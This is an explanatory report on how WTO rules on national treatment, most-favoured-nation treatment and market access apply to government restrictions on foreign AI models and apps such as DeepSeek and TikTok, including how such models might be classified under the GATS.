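# National Treatment and Security-Based Restrictions on Foreign AI Models

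## The trade rules that a ban on foreign AI can break

In 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove products from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and stop buying them, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The same agencies can buy OpenAI's ChatGPT models at a 50 per cent discount under an agreement set to begin on October 1, 2026, according to the GSA, the federal government's central purchasing agency.

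Such an order could be legal under American law and still break commitments the United States has made to other governments in the treaties of the World Trade Organization (WTO), the body through which most of the world's governments make and enforce rules for trade among themselves. These treaties contain several duties not to discriminate, the best known of which is national treatment, the duty to treat foreign goods, services or suppliers no less favourably than like domestic ones. The treaties also contain exceptions, including one for national security, and governments that restrict foreign AI models usually cite security, data protection or safety.

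### The WTO and its members

The WTO began work in 1995, replacing a looser arrangement built around a 1947 treaty on trade in goods. It has 166 members, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Is the World Trade Organization?* In the foreword to *Trading with Intelligence* (2025), a WTO report on AI and trade, Director-General Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala wrote that the organisation matters as a forum for discussion as well as for its rules and adjudication of disputes.

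The WTO's members are governments, a few customs territories that run their own trade policy, such as Hong Kong, and the European Union, which is a member alongside its own member states. China joined in 2001 and Russia in 2012. The United States was a founding member and still takes part despite its disagreements with the organisation. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026) reported that, at a General Council meeting on October 5–6, 2026, US delegates criticised the Director-General for accepting the formal deposit of an electronic-commerce agreement among some of the members, and the EU defended her right to accept it.

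A country must negotiate to join the WTO, and members owe it none of the duties described here until it joins. The WTO (2026) reported in November that Ethiopia was still negotiating with individual members over access to its market. Until Ethiopia joins, a member could bar an Ethiopian chatbot without breaking any WTO rule.

The two agreements that matter most for AI are the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which covers goods, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which covers services. Both bind every WTO member. Narrower treaties cover areas such as technical standards for products, intellectual property and government purchasing. The treaty on government purchasing binds only the members that chose to sign it.

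Only a WTO member can bring a complaint, and only against another member. DeepSeek therefore cannot sue the United States at the WTO, and if China complained about an action by the Department of Homeland Security, its complaint would be against the United States. A company that has lost a market must persuade its own government to take up the case, and that government may decline, for example because it has restrictions of its own that it does not want a tribunal to examine. The treaties bind governments, so a bank that decides for itself to block DeepSeek on staff laptops does not breach them.

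### National treatment, MFN and market access

National treatment requires a government to treat foreign products, services and suppliers no less favourably than like domestic ones. Article III of the GATT applies this duty to internal taxes and to laws that affect the sale, purchase, distribution or use of a product inside the country. Article XVII of the GATS applies it to services and the companies that supply them. Treatment is less favourable if it changes the conditions of competition to the disadvantage of the foreign side. A government can therefore regulate foreign and domestic suppliers differently without breaching the duty, and can breach it with a rule worded the same for everyone. Products, services or suppliers are "like" if they compete closely enough for a comparison to make sense. Two general-purpose chatbots that compete for the same office customers are a fairly easy case.

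Most-favoured-nation treatment (MFN) is the duty to treat each trading partner no less favourably than any other. A member must give all other members the best treatment it gives any country, so despite its name, the duty does not favour one country over the rest.

Which of the two duties a ban engages depends on which country imposes it. If the United States banned DeepSeek but not ChatGPT, it would favour a domestic supplier, and the complaint would be about national treatment. If it also left the French company Mistral alone, China could add an MFN complaint. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). If a country in South Korea's position went further and closed its whole market to DeepSeek but not ChatGPT,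 it would favour one foreign supplier over another. That would be mainly an MFN problem, and a national treatment problem only to the extent that a local chatbot also gained.

The market access rule in Article XVI of the GATS concerns quantity. It lists limits that a member may not impose in a service sector that it has promised to open. The International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide*, a US government summary, gives as examples quotas on the number of suppliers, caps on the number of people they employ and limits on foreign capital. A limit can break the rule without discriminating by nationality, so a cap of five chatbot licences in such a sector breaks it even if all five go to foreign companies.

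A complete prohibition counts as a quota of zero. Antigua and Barbuda established this in a dispute with the United States, which prohibited online gambling under federal law but had promised to open "other recreational services" to foreign suppliers. In 2005 the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeal court, ruled that this promise covered gambling and that the prohibition was a numerical limit set at zero. Critics object that the American ban regulated only how bets could be supplied, since it stopped domestic and foreign companies alike from supplying them at a distance, and that the Appellate Body had turned ordinary regulation into a forbidden quota. The objection has some force, but the ruling stands. A government that prohibited a dangerous kind of AI system could therefore breach its market access commitments even if the rule were origin-neutral, meaning that it set the same requirement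 for everyone.

For goods, Article XI of the GATT prohibits import bans and import quotas in general, whatever the sector.

A single measure can breach one, two or all three of these duties, depending on how a government drafts it. Suppose a country has promised, without reservations, to open its market for the kind of service that chatbots provide. Domestic, American and Chinese companies all sell chatbots there, and the government worries that user data will leak. The table shows five measures it might adopt, assuming the chatbots are alike and leaving exceptions aside.

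| Form of the measure | National treatment | MFN | Market access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every provider must pass a yearly security audit | No breach on its face | No breach on its face | No breach |
| Only foreign providers must pass the audit | Breach | No breach | No breach |
| Only Chinese providers must pass the audit | Breach | Breach | No breach |
| No Chinese provider may operate | Breach | Breach | Breach |
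| No provider of any nationality may operate | No breach | No breach | Breach |

The third and fourth rows are origin-based restrictions, meaning rules that apply because of the nationality of a product, service or supplier. They resemble what governments tend to do in practice. Joshua Meltzer, a trade specialist at the Brookings Institution, argued in *Cybersecurity, digital trade, and data flows* (2020) that a cybersecurity rule may violate commitments under the WTO and free trade agreements if it treats goods, services or data from high-risk countries such as China less favourably than those from safer ones.

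### Why services need a commitment

If the country had never promised to open the sector, the national treatment and market access entries would drop out of the table, and only the MFN breaches would remain.

The GATS has few general obligations. UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, names MFN and transparency as the most notable. National treatment and market access apply only if a member has made a commitment for the sector, which is a promise in its GATS schedule to open that sector. National treatment for goods requires no such promise. It covers every imported product, including products on which the importing country never agreed to limit its tariffs.

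National treatment is a general duty under the GATT but not under the GATS, because governments protect goods and services differently. A country that wants to protect its car makers can charge a tariff at the border, within limits agreed under the GATT, but it must treat foreign cars equally once they are inside. Services usually don't pass through customs. When a user in Jakarta types a question into a chatbot that runs on servers in California, customs officers have nothing to tax. Governments therefore protect their own service companies mostly through domestic rules, such as who may hold a licence, where data must be stored and how much of a company foreigners may own. A general duty of national treatment would have removed most of that protection as soon as the GATS took effect. The governments that negotiated the agreement were not ready for that, so each chose the sectors in which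 the duty would apply.

They wrote the choices down in a standard format, which CAREC's *General Agreement on Trade in Services*, a set of training slides from an economic cooperation programme in Central Asia, lays out. Each row of a schedule names a sector or sub-sector. Separate columns hold the limits on market access and the limits on national treatment, and within each column the country makes an entry for each of four ways to supply a service:

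1. Cross-border supply, where the service travels and the people stay put, as with a chatbot that runs on foreign servers.
2. Consumption abroad, where the customer goes to the supplier's country.
3. Commercial presence, where the supplier opens a branch or subsidiary in the customer's country.
4. Presence of natural persons, where the supplier sends staff.

In a country's schedule, "None" means no limitations, and so a full commitment, while "Unbound" means that the country has made no commitment. A country that lists "None" for cross-border supply and "Unbound" for commercial presence would therefore have to let a foreign chatbot reach its users over the internet, but could refuse the same company a local office.

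A country can withdraw a commitment, but Article XXI of the WTO's *General Agreement on Trade in Services* (1995) requires it to negotiate compensation with the members harmed by the change. Countries could also list exemptions from MFN, though in principle only when they joined.

Most schedules date from the 1990s or from the year a country joined the WTO. According to the WTO's introduction to the GATS, members began a new round of services talks in January 2000, which later became part of the Doha negotiations. Those negotiations never produced a new general set of commitments. No one who wrote the original schedules had large language models in mind, so anyone challenging a restriction on these models has to argue from entries such as "data processing services".

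### From a restriction to a ruling

A legal analysis of any restriction runs through four questions, and the order matters because an early answer can end the matter.

These trade rules apply only to government measures that affect trade in a good or a service. For national treatment or market access in services, the country must also have made a commitment covering the sector and the way the service is supplied. Article XIII of the GATS exempts services that government agencies buy for their own use from national treatment, MFN and market access, and the GATT has a similar exemption from national treatment for goods. A tribunal may therefore never reach the question of whether the federal DeepSeek order breaches these rules, but it would reach that question for a ban on public use of the same chatbot.

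The next step is to ask whether the measure discriminates, meaning that it treats the foreign product or supplier worse than a like domestic one or a like one from another country. In a service sector that the country has committed to open, a quota or total exclusion is also examined at this step, even if it does not discriminate. The complaining government has to prove the breach.

If a ban breaks one of these rules, the government that imposed it has to show that an exception excuses it. The general exceptions, Article XX of the GATT and Article XIV of the GATS, permit measures necessary for aims such as public order, privacy and safety. The security exception, Article XXI of the GATT and Article XIV *bis* of the GATS, permits certain measures to protect essential security interests. Separate provisions let members of a free trade agreement treat one another better than they treat everyone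 else. Meltzer notes that governments long avoided relying on the security exception at the WTO because they worried it was open to abuse, and preferred to settle such disputes through diplomacy.

If a ban breaks WTO rules and no exception applies, the WTO can call on the member to bring the ban into line, but it cannot strike down a national law. If the member refuses, the WTO can authorise the complaining government to retaliate, usually with trade restrictions of its own.

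A dispute starts when the complaining government requests consultations with the other. If they don't settle within 60 days, the complaining government can request a panel, the WTO's first-instance tribunal, which normally has three members. The accused government can delay the panel but can't block it on its own. The panel reads written arguments, holds hearings and issues a report on whether the measure breaches the rules. Either side may appeal, but the Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019.

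## What governments have restricted, and how

Governments have used six main kinds of restriction on foreign AI models and apps, which differ mainly in who has to obey them. A ban that covers official devices limits what civil servants may install at work, while blocking an app affects everyone in the country.

| Kind of restriction | Who has to obey | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on official devices | Public employees, sometimes contractors and visitors | Virginia's ban on DeepSeek (2025) |
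| Exclusion from public purchasing | Government agencies and their suppliers | The US federal order against DeepSeek (2026) |
| Blocking, or removal from app stores | Internet providers, app stores or the developer | India's block on TikTok (2020) |
| Forced sale | The owner, which otherwise loses access to the market | The US law on TikTok (2024) |
| Limit on data transfers | Companies that hold personal data | Ireland's decision against TikTok (2025) |
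| Designation as a risk | Anyone whom another rule forbids to deal with those on the list | The EU's planned list of high-risk suppliers (proposed in 2026) |

### Bans on official devices

DeepSeek, which belongs to the Hangzhou hedge fund High-Flyer, released its R1 model in January 2025, and by the end of the month its app was the most downloaded in the United States. Many governments responded by keeping DeepSeek off their own computers and phones. According to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025), the Pentagon's IT agency began blocking it on January 28, after reports that staff had used it on government devices for about two days. The Navy told its members not to use the model even privately, because of "potential security and ethical concerns associated with the model's origin and usage".

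*Banning the Use of DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence on State Government Technology* (2025), an executive order that Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin signed on February 11, bars state employees from downloading or using any DeepSeek application on state devices and contractors from doing so on state equipment. It also bars anyone from doing so over a state wireless network, including visitors using their own phones. The only exception is for public safety work that a state secretary has certified. Youngkin relied on his powers as the state's chief executive, as he had in 2022 when he banned TikTok and the Chinese messaging app WeChat from state devices. The DeepSeek order stands until a governor amends or rescinds it.

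Youngkin gave several reasons. Security researchers had found code in the app that could send login details to China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company. They also found that the iPhone version could send data unencrypted, and that DeepSeek had left a database of chat histories exposed. Youngkin also cited a test by Cisco, an American network equipment company, in which the model blocked none of the harmful prompts.

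Texas was the first state to act, and its restrictions now extend well beyond DeepSeek. On January 31, 2025, Governor Greg Abbott added DeepSeek and five other apps to a list of prohibited technologies, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces Ban On Chinese AI, Social Media Apps* (2025). State employees and contractors may not use anything on the list on state devices or on personal devices they use for work. Abbott added 26 more names a year later, after a threat assessment by the state's cybersecurity command, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Updates Texas’ Prohibited Technologies List* (2026). The additions include most of China's other leading AI developers, such as Alibaba, Baidu, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, as well as the battery maker CATL and the clothing retailer Shein. DeepSeek was still on the list in February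 2026, when the state's transport department published its own version, TxDOT's *Prohibited Technologies List* (2026). That version also includes the Swiss arm of Kaspersky, a Russian security software company.

New York's ban on DeepSeek dates from February 10, 2025 and covers devices and networks that the state's IT office manages. Governor Kathy Hochul justified it partly by citing DeepSeek's connection to foreign surveillance and censorship, according to The Hill's *DeepSeek banned from NY state government devices*. In October 2026, a Reuters report on the federal order, published in The Express Tribune as *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026), listed New York, Virginia and Tennessee among the states with such restrictions.

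Other governments imposed similar restrictions. Australia banned DeepSeek from all government devices in February 2025, and the Czech Republic banned all DeepSeek services throughout its public administration in July 2025. Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026), a Reuters survey, lists both bans and does not report that either had been lifted or eased by January 2026. The Dutch government barred its civil servants from using the app under a general policy on countries with offensive cyber programmes. India's finance ministry instead asked its staff to avoid both DeepSeek and ChatGPT for official work, because either could expose confidential documents.

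### The federal purchasing ban on DeepSeek

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) went further than a device ban by ordering civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek AI. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), which quotes the official notice closely, dates the order's release to July 24, 2026. The public learned of it only in October, when the notice appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued the order under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, after a recommendation from the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which reviews risks in what the government buys.

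The purchasing ban also covers DeepSeek's affiliates, lists of pre-approved products and online marketplaces. An agency that wants to keep a DeepSeek product must request an exception and give a "compelling justification", such as harm to its essential work. DHS's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency decides on the requests, which are due within 60 days of the order's issuance. Counted from July 24, that period ended on September 22, about four weeks before the notice appeared, although Bot Mutiny points out that the notice does not explain how to count the 60 days.

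The order does not cover national security systems. Congress had already targeted the use of DeepSeek in the intelligence agencies' national security systems in a law of December 2025, according to a TechCrunch report that Bot Mutiny summarises. The order does not stop private businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek, as The Korea Times noted. Woollacott (2026), in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, reported that it applies to contractors and subcontractors as well as to agencies such as the Treasury and the State Department. Under the regulations that implement the 2018 Act, published in the eCFR, the online edition of federal rules, such an order can bind those outside the government only if they are contractors or subcontractors.

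The order's widest provision also requires agencies to remove "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". DeepSeek publishes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. An American company could build a coding assistant on one of them and run it in a data centre in Ohio without sending any prompts to DeepSeek. The wording seems to cover that assistant too, and Woollacott reads it as covering any technology built with the aid of DeepSeek's models.

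Most of the reasons DHS gave would not apply to the assistant in Ohio, because they concern data sent to DeepSeek. DHS wrote that DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the authorities have wide powers to access private companies' systems, that DeepSeek's own service collects personal information when users open accounts, and that officials' prompts could give China useful intelligence. The only reason quoted from the notice that would apply to a downloaded copy is that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". DHS also cited research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app, but a flaw in an app is not evidence of a flaw in the model's parameters.

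Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company, faced an order under the 2018 Act before DeepSeek did. *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*, a commentary by the law firm PilieroMazza, describes a September 2025 order in which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence excluded Acronis from purchases by the intelligence agencies. Officials can therefore use the Act against a supplier from any country, and each order names the supplier.

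### Blocking and removal from app stores

Some governments have tried to keep a foreign product from the general public, as Italy and South Korea did with DeepSeek in early 2025. Both acted through their privacy regulators, with very different results.

The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek on January 28, 2025 what personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it had not entered the Italian market and that EU data protection law did not apply to it. By January 30 the app had disappeared from the Italian app stores, but the Garante's order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), records that people in Italy could still reach the website. The order forbids DeepSeek to process the data of people in Italy, which a chatbot must do to serve them. The legal basis is the EU's General Data Protection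 Regulation (GDPR), which applies to companies of any nationality that offer services to people in the EU. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), a survey of the regulatory response, reports that the ban was still in force at the end of January 2026.

The Garante had treated an American company much the same way in March 2023, when it banned ChatGPT over similar failings, such as poor information for users and weak age checks. It lifted the ban within weeks, after OpenAI made changes.

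South Korea's privacy regulator suspended new downloads of the DeepSeek app in mid-February 2025, after the company admitted neglecting some of the country's data protection rules. DeepSeek cooperated, and the app was available again at the end of April. Christakis and Raj attribute DeepSeek's cooperation partly to the Korean regulator's record of tough enforcement. South Korea now has no general restriction on the app. The blocks on ministry computers were a separate measure.

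Germany used a less direct method. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act and asked them to remove it from their stores. Such a notice obliges a platform to consider the complaint, but the platform decides what to do. A WTO challenge to such an arrangement would have to address the fact that a private company made the final decision.

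Christakis and Raj found that regulation helped keep DeepSeek's market share low in the West, while its downloads worldwide rose by 960 per cent in the nine months after R1 came out. They note that European regulators may have deepened Europe's dependence on American AI by restraining a Chinese competitor.

India's action against TikTok is the clearest example of a block on an entire service. On June 29, 2020, two weeks after Indian and Chinese soldiers fought on their disputed border, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology banned 59 apps with Chinese links. TikTok, the largest of them, had about 200 million users in India. The ministry used section 69A of the Information Technology Act 2000, which lets the government order internet companies to block content in the interests of sovereignty, defence or public order. It said that the apps were sending users' data to servers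 abroad without authorisation and that hostile actors could exploit the data. Apple and Google removed TikTok from their Indian stores, and internet providers blocked it.

The ministry later blocked several hundred more apps. TikTok's website briefly became reachable for some users in August 2025, but the government denied that it had lifted the ban. China has objected to the ban at the WTO.

### The forced sale of TikTok

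In April 2024, President Joe Biden signed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which gave TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, a choice between selling the app and losing the American market. The act forbids app stores and hosting companies to distribute, update or host an app that a "foreign adversary" (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea) controls. Penalties can reach $5,000 for each user, but the act does not forbid anyone to use TikTok. An app counts as controlled if, for example, people or companies based in one of those countries own at least 20 per cent of the business.

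The Act names ByteDance and TikTok. The president can add other apps, but only if they have more than a million monthly users and let users see content made by other users. A chatbot whose users see only their own conversations would probably not qualify, so the Act is poorly suited to restricting DeepSeek.

ByteDance had until January 19, 2025 to avoid the ban through a "qualified divestiture", a sale that ended both Chinese control and any continuing cooperation on the video recommendation algorithm.

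TikTok argued that the Act violated the right to free speech. The government defended it on the grounds that China could collect sensitive data about 170 million American users and secretly manipulate what they saw. On January 17, 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Act in *TikTok v. Garland*, relying only on the data argument and finding that Congress would have passed the law for that reason alone. In a separate opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed the Court's decision not to rely on the manipulation argument, because he thought that what one person considers covert manipulation another could consider editorial judgment.

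On January 20, 2025, President Donald Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the Act for 75 days, and he repeatedly extended the period while his administration negotiated a sale. In September 2025 he declared that a proposed joint venture would count as a qualified divestiture, and the deal closed on January 22, 2026.

TikTok's American business now belongs to a joint venture with a majority of American directors. The software company Oracle, the American investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi, each own 15 per cent. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, just below the Act's threshold. Oracle stores American users' data. The joint venture licenses the recommendation algorithm from ByteDance and is to retrain it on that data. ByteDance still runs advertising and online shopping. It is debatable whether this licence is the kind of cooperation the Act was meant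 to end. The Act leaves that judgment to the president, who has approved the deal.

TikTok is therefore legal in the United States, under new owners, and remains blocked in India.

### Limits on data transfers

A government can restrict where an app's data goes without banning the app. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises TikTok for the EU because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin, fined it €530 million in May 2025. Most of the fine was for letting staff in China remotely access European users' data without guaranteeing protection equivalent to the EU's. The commission also ordered TikTok to stop the transfers unless they complied with EU rules within six months. TikTok contested the decision.

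The GDPR rule behind that decision covers transfers to any country outside the EU whose data protection the European Commission has not recognised as adequate. In 2023 the same Irish commission fined Meta, the American owner of Facebook, €1.2 billion for transfers to the United States and ordered it to suspend them.

The United States instead names countries. A Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 restricts deals that would give China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive data. The threshold depends on the type of data and is 10,000 people for health records. The rule also covers companies owned by the listed countries' governments or nationals. It could apply if an American hospital group contracted to run its patients' records through a chatbot hosted in China. The same contract with a Canadian company would fall outside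 the rule unless the data went on to a listed country.

### Designating suppliers and countries as risky

Some governments list untrustworthy suppliers or countries and attach legal consequences to the listing. The EU is considering such a system. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed revising the Cybersecurity Act, which governs the EU's cybersecurity agency and its certification of secure products. The revision would let the Commission designate "countries posing cybersecurity concerns", based on factors such as whether a country's laws require companies to report software flaws to the state before anyone has fixed them.

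The Commission could then list a company as a high-risk supplier if such a country or its nationals control it. Operators in 18 critical sectors, such as energy, transport and health, could have to keep those suppliers' components out of their most sensitive systems. Mobile networks would have 36 months to remove them. The proposal is aimed mainly at telecommunications equipment and does not single out AI models. But it covers software, so it could probably apply to a model built into a power company's control system.

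The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, must both approve it and can change it. Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker most likely to suffer, objects that the rules would exclude suppliers because of their country of origin, without evidence about their products.

A designation can also apply to a domestic company. In early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, a supply-chain risk, which barred military contractors from doing business with it. GigaLaw's *Trump Orders U.S. Agencies to Stop Using Anthropic's Products* notes that the government had previously used this process only against foreign companies. Trump also told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out, according to *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply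 Chain Risk*, a commentary by another law firm, Polsinelli.

The dispute began over Anthropic's limits on military uses of Claude. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In a parallel case, a court in California had found that a similar designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation. The United States can cite the dispute in response to claims that it discriminates against foreign AI companies, because it has shut an American one out of military work.

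### China's limits on foreign AI services

China restricts foreign AI more heavily than the governments that restrict DeepSeek do. Its internet filters block ChatGPT and most other leading American chatbots for users without software to get around them. OpenAI and Anthropic also refuse to serve customers in mainland China. Those refusals are company decisions and do not breach WTO rules, but they make it harder to tell how much trade the Chinese government's own measures prevent.

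The main Chinese rules on chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in China and exempt companies that use AI only internally. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Output must reflect "core socialist values" and must not, for example, incite people to overthrow the state. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, can have it blocked.

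Most of these duties formally apply equally to Chinese and foreign companies, but in practice Chinese companies run the chatbots available to the Chinese public. Apple lets iPhone users elsewhere connect to ChatGPT, but it turned to Alibaba for the AI features of its phones in China.

China has also excluded foreign suppliers by name. In May 2023 the Cyberspace Administration announced that Micron, an American maker of memory chips, had failed a security review, and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying its products. The Micron order resembles the US order against DeepSeek but also binds private operators.

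### How common these measures have become

Global Trade Alert, a research project that records government measures affecting trade, has counted how often governments give security as their reason. Sancho (2026), in *The Services Turn in Trade Securitisation*, reported that governments justified 327 new measures on services on security grounds between January and June 2026, more than in any full year before 2025. Services rose from 12 per cent of all security-justified measures in 2022 to 42 per cent in 2026, while goods fell from 94 to 66 per cent. The shares overlap because one measure can affect both.

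The project's figure of 327 includes any measure that a government justified by national security, supply chain security or geopolitical concern. It also includes sanctions, which make up 57 per cent of the security-justified services measures since 2022. Most of these are Western sanctions connected with the conflicts involving Russia and Iran, and they cover matters such as finance and shipping insurance that have little to do with AI. Even without sanctions, Sancho finds that services measures increased more than sixfold between 2022 and 2025, and goods measures about two and a half times.

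Some measures do not shut foreigners out. Sancho found 86 services measures for which governments cited supply chain security but neither of the other two motives. Of these, 59 concerned management consulting and information technology, mostly cloud services, data centres and AI. Her examples include tax incentives that Thailand granted to two data centre projects in May 2026. Another example, the Cloud and AI Development Act that the European Commission proposed in June 2026, is much closer to the measures against DeepSeek. It would limit public purchases of cloud services to providers established in the EU.

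The count therefore shows that governments increasingly use security to justify measures on services, and that a good share of these measures concern the infrastructure on which AI runs, but it does not show how many governments have restricted foreign AI models.

### Three reasons that governments give

Governments tend to give several reasons at once for restricting foreign AI models. Three of them are worth considering separately because they depend on different facts and call for different remedies.

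The most common reason for restricting DeepSeek is **foreign access to data**, the fear that a foreign government will obtain information about users. The Supreme Court relied on the same reason in the TikTok case. The danger depends on where the data goes and which government can demand it, so a company can reduce it by keeping the data elsewhere, as the TikTok joint venture does by storing American data with Oracle. The danger mostly disappears when a user runs an open-weight model on her own computer, unless the software around the model sends data out.

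**Hostile manipulation** is the fear that a foreign government will deliberately use a product against its users, for example by promoting or suppressing political videos, making a chatbot censor its answers, or hiding malicious code in a model. Taiwan mentioned censorship when it banned DeepSeek from government departments, as did New York. Storing data locally does not prevent manipulation, because a bias or hidden instruction can be in the model's parameters, which are part of every copy. Evidence is also harder to find. In the TikTok case, the American government acknowledged that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States, and based its argument on what China could do in future.

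**Unsafe model behaviour** is a risk even when no hostile government is involved. A model that its developer trained or tested badly may explain to a criminal how to write malware or give a patient false medical information. Virginia's governor gave this reason when he cited the Cisco test. Italy's competition authority investigated whether DeepSeek had failed to warn users that its answers might be false, and closed the case after the company accepted binding commitments. Because a model from any country can fail in these ways, a government could address the risk with an origin-neutral rule that sets the same test for every model. Most of the measures against DeepSeek and TikTok instead name a company or a country.

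## Whether an AI model is a good or a service

National treatment depends on a country's commitments under the GATS, which covers services, but not under the GATT, which covers goods. India never promised to open its market to computer services from abroad, so it could probably block every foreign chatbot without breaching national treatment. It would still owe national treatment to an imported robot that contained the same model.

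WTO members have never settled which agreement covers products that travel electronically, according to Jose (2026) in *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*, a report for the International Institute for Sustainable Development. In 1998 they set up a work programme on electronic commerce and gave parts of the question to both their goods council and their services council. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, an article in the Journal of World Trade, argues that classifying generative AI as goods in general is untenable. That seems right for most present uses of AI, but the answer can depend on how a model reaches its user.

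### Four forms of the same model

**A chatbot used over the internet** fits the GATS best. A person in Lyon who types a question into DeepSeek's website receives an answer but no product. The phone app is a downloaded program, but it does little without the company's servers, so a panel would probably treat it as part of the service. Deciding which kind of service the chatbot is would be harder.

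**Access through a programming interface** (API) lets a customer's own software send requests to the model, and the customer pays for the amount of text processed. This is the clearest case for the GATS, but other companies often use the API to build products for the public, which complicates a claim. If a tutoring company in Manila builds its app on DeepSeek's API and the Philippine government bans the app, the ban applies to a domestic supplier, but DeepSeek loses a customer. The GATS applies to measures "affecting trade in services", so China could probably still complain about the lost API sales.

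**Downloaded open weights** are the most disputed form. The weights are a complete file that a user can store, copy and run without further contact with the developer. A disk containing the same file would pass through customs as a good, and it's odd for the file's legal status to depend on how it is delivered.

Countries wrote their tariff schedules for physical things, and downloads do not pass through customs. The EU has long held that electronic transmissions can include services under the GATS. Some trade scholars treat downloaded films, books and software as goods because shops once sold them in physical form, but nobody ever sold large language models that way. Indonesia is the only WTO member known to have created a tariff heading for software and other digital goods sent electronically. It set the duty at zero in 2018 and has since promised the United States to remove such headings.

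The GATS is more likely to apply than the GATT, but this is uncertain. Even if the GATS applies, there is a second difficulty. Once an American company has downloaded the weights and runs them in Ohio, its customers are buying an American service. China could complain that a ban stops DeepSeek from distributing its model, but it would find it harder to complain on behalf of the Ohio company.

A model built into a physical device belongs mainly under the GATT. In a 1997 dispute over Canadian measures against foreign magazines, Canada argued that its tax concerned advertising, a service. The Appellate Body answered that a magazine's articles and advertisements may resemble services but combine to form a physical product. The same reasoning covers a driving model installed in a car. An American rule of January 2025 therefore restricts goods, even though it targets software. Starting with model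 year 2027, it bars cars whose automated driving software comes from companies under Chinese or Russian control.

Many devices combine a good with a service. A smart speaker is a good, but it may send every question to a model on a foreign server, and the answers are a service. A ban on the speaker could then breach the trade agreements on both goods and services.

### Finding chatbots in a list from 1991

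Most members based their GATS schedules on a list of about 160 sub-sectors that the GATT secretariat drew up in July 1991, which trade lawyers call W/120. The list refers to codes in the provisional CPC, a United Nations product classification from the same year, which describe each service in more detail. Computer and related services have five entries: advice on installing hardware, software implementation, data processing, database services and "other".

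At least 77 countries made commitments on data processing (code 843). *CPC與W120對照表*, a Taiwanese table that matches the CPC and W/120 lists, shows that this category covers preparing input by means such as key punching, processing and tabulating data, and renting computer time. An API customer sends data to someone else's computer, pays for the processing and gets the result back. Apart from the key punching, this is close to what officials described in 1991.

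A chatbot does the same thing for consumers, but other entries could also cover it. Shin-yi Peng's *Data-Driven Platform as Service* describes a similar debate over Google's search engine, in which commentators argued for and against six sub-sectors. W/120 adds to the confusion by also listing code 843 in its telecommunications chapter, beside "on-line information and/or data processing".

Under the UN classification, a more specific description takes precedence over a more general one. If that doesn't settle the matter, a mixed service is classified by whatever gives it its essential character. An AI system that diagnoses skin cancer is therefore probably a medical service, and a country that opened its market to foreign data processing but not to foreign medical services could exclude it. A general chatbot that drafts contracts and helps with homework has no specific entry, so data processing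 is the best candidate, partly because no other category fits better. Soprana's doctoral thesis on AI policy and trade law lists this uncertainty among the factors that affect how tightly the GATS constrains governments.

### Whether old commitments cover new technology

Governments that made commitments in the 1990s can object that they never agreed to open their markets to language models. Two governments made similar objections about earlier technologies, and both lost.

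In *US–Gambling*, which Antigua and Barbuda brought, the United States argued that it had always regulated remote gambling tightly and had never meant to open its market to online betting. The panel found that a commitment on cross-border supply covers every means of delivery, including mail, telephone and the internet, unless the schedule excludes some of them. Lawyers call this principle technological neutrality. The United States appealed other findings but not this one, so the Appellate Body did not review it.

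In *China–Publications and Audiovisual Products*, China had promised to let joint ventures with foreign companies distribute sound recordings, but its laws barred them from distributing music online. China argued that its promise covered only physical copies, since the first online music services in the country appeared after it had negotiated its entry to the WTO, and that members wanting access to the online market should negotiate for it. The United States answered that members would then have to renegotiate their commitments every time a new technology appeared. In December 2009, the Appellate Body sided with the United States, reasoning that GATS commitments last indefinitely and that China had used generic terms, whose meaning can change over time.

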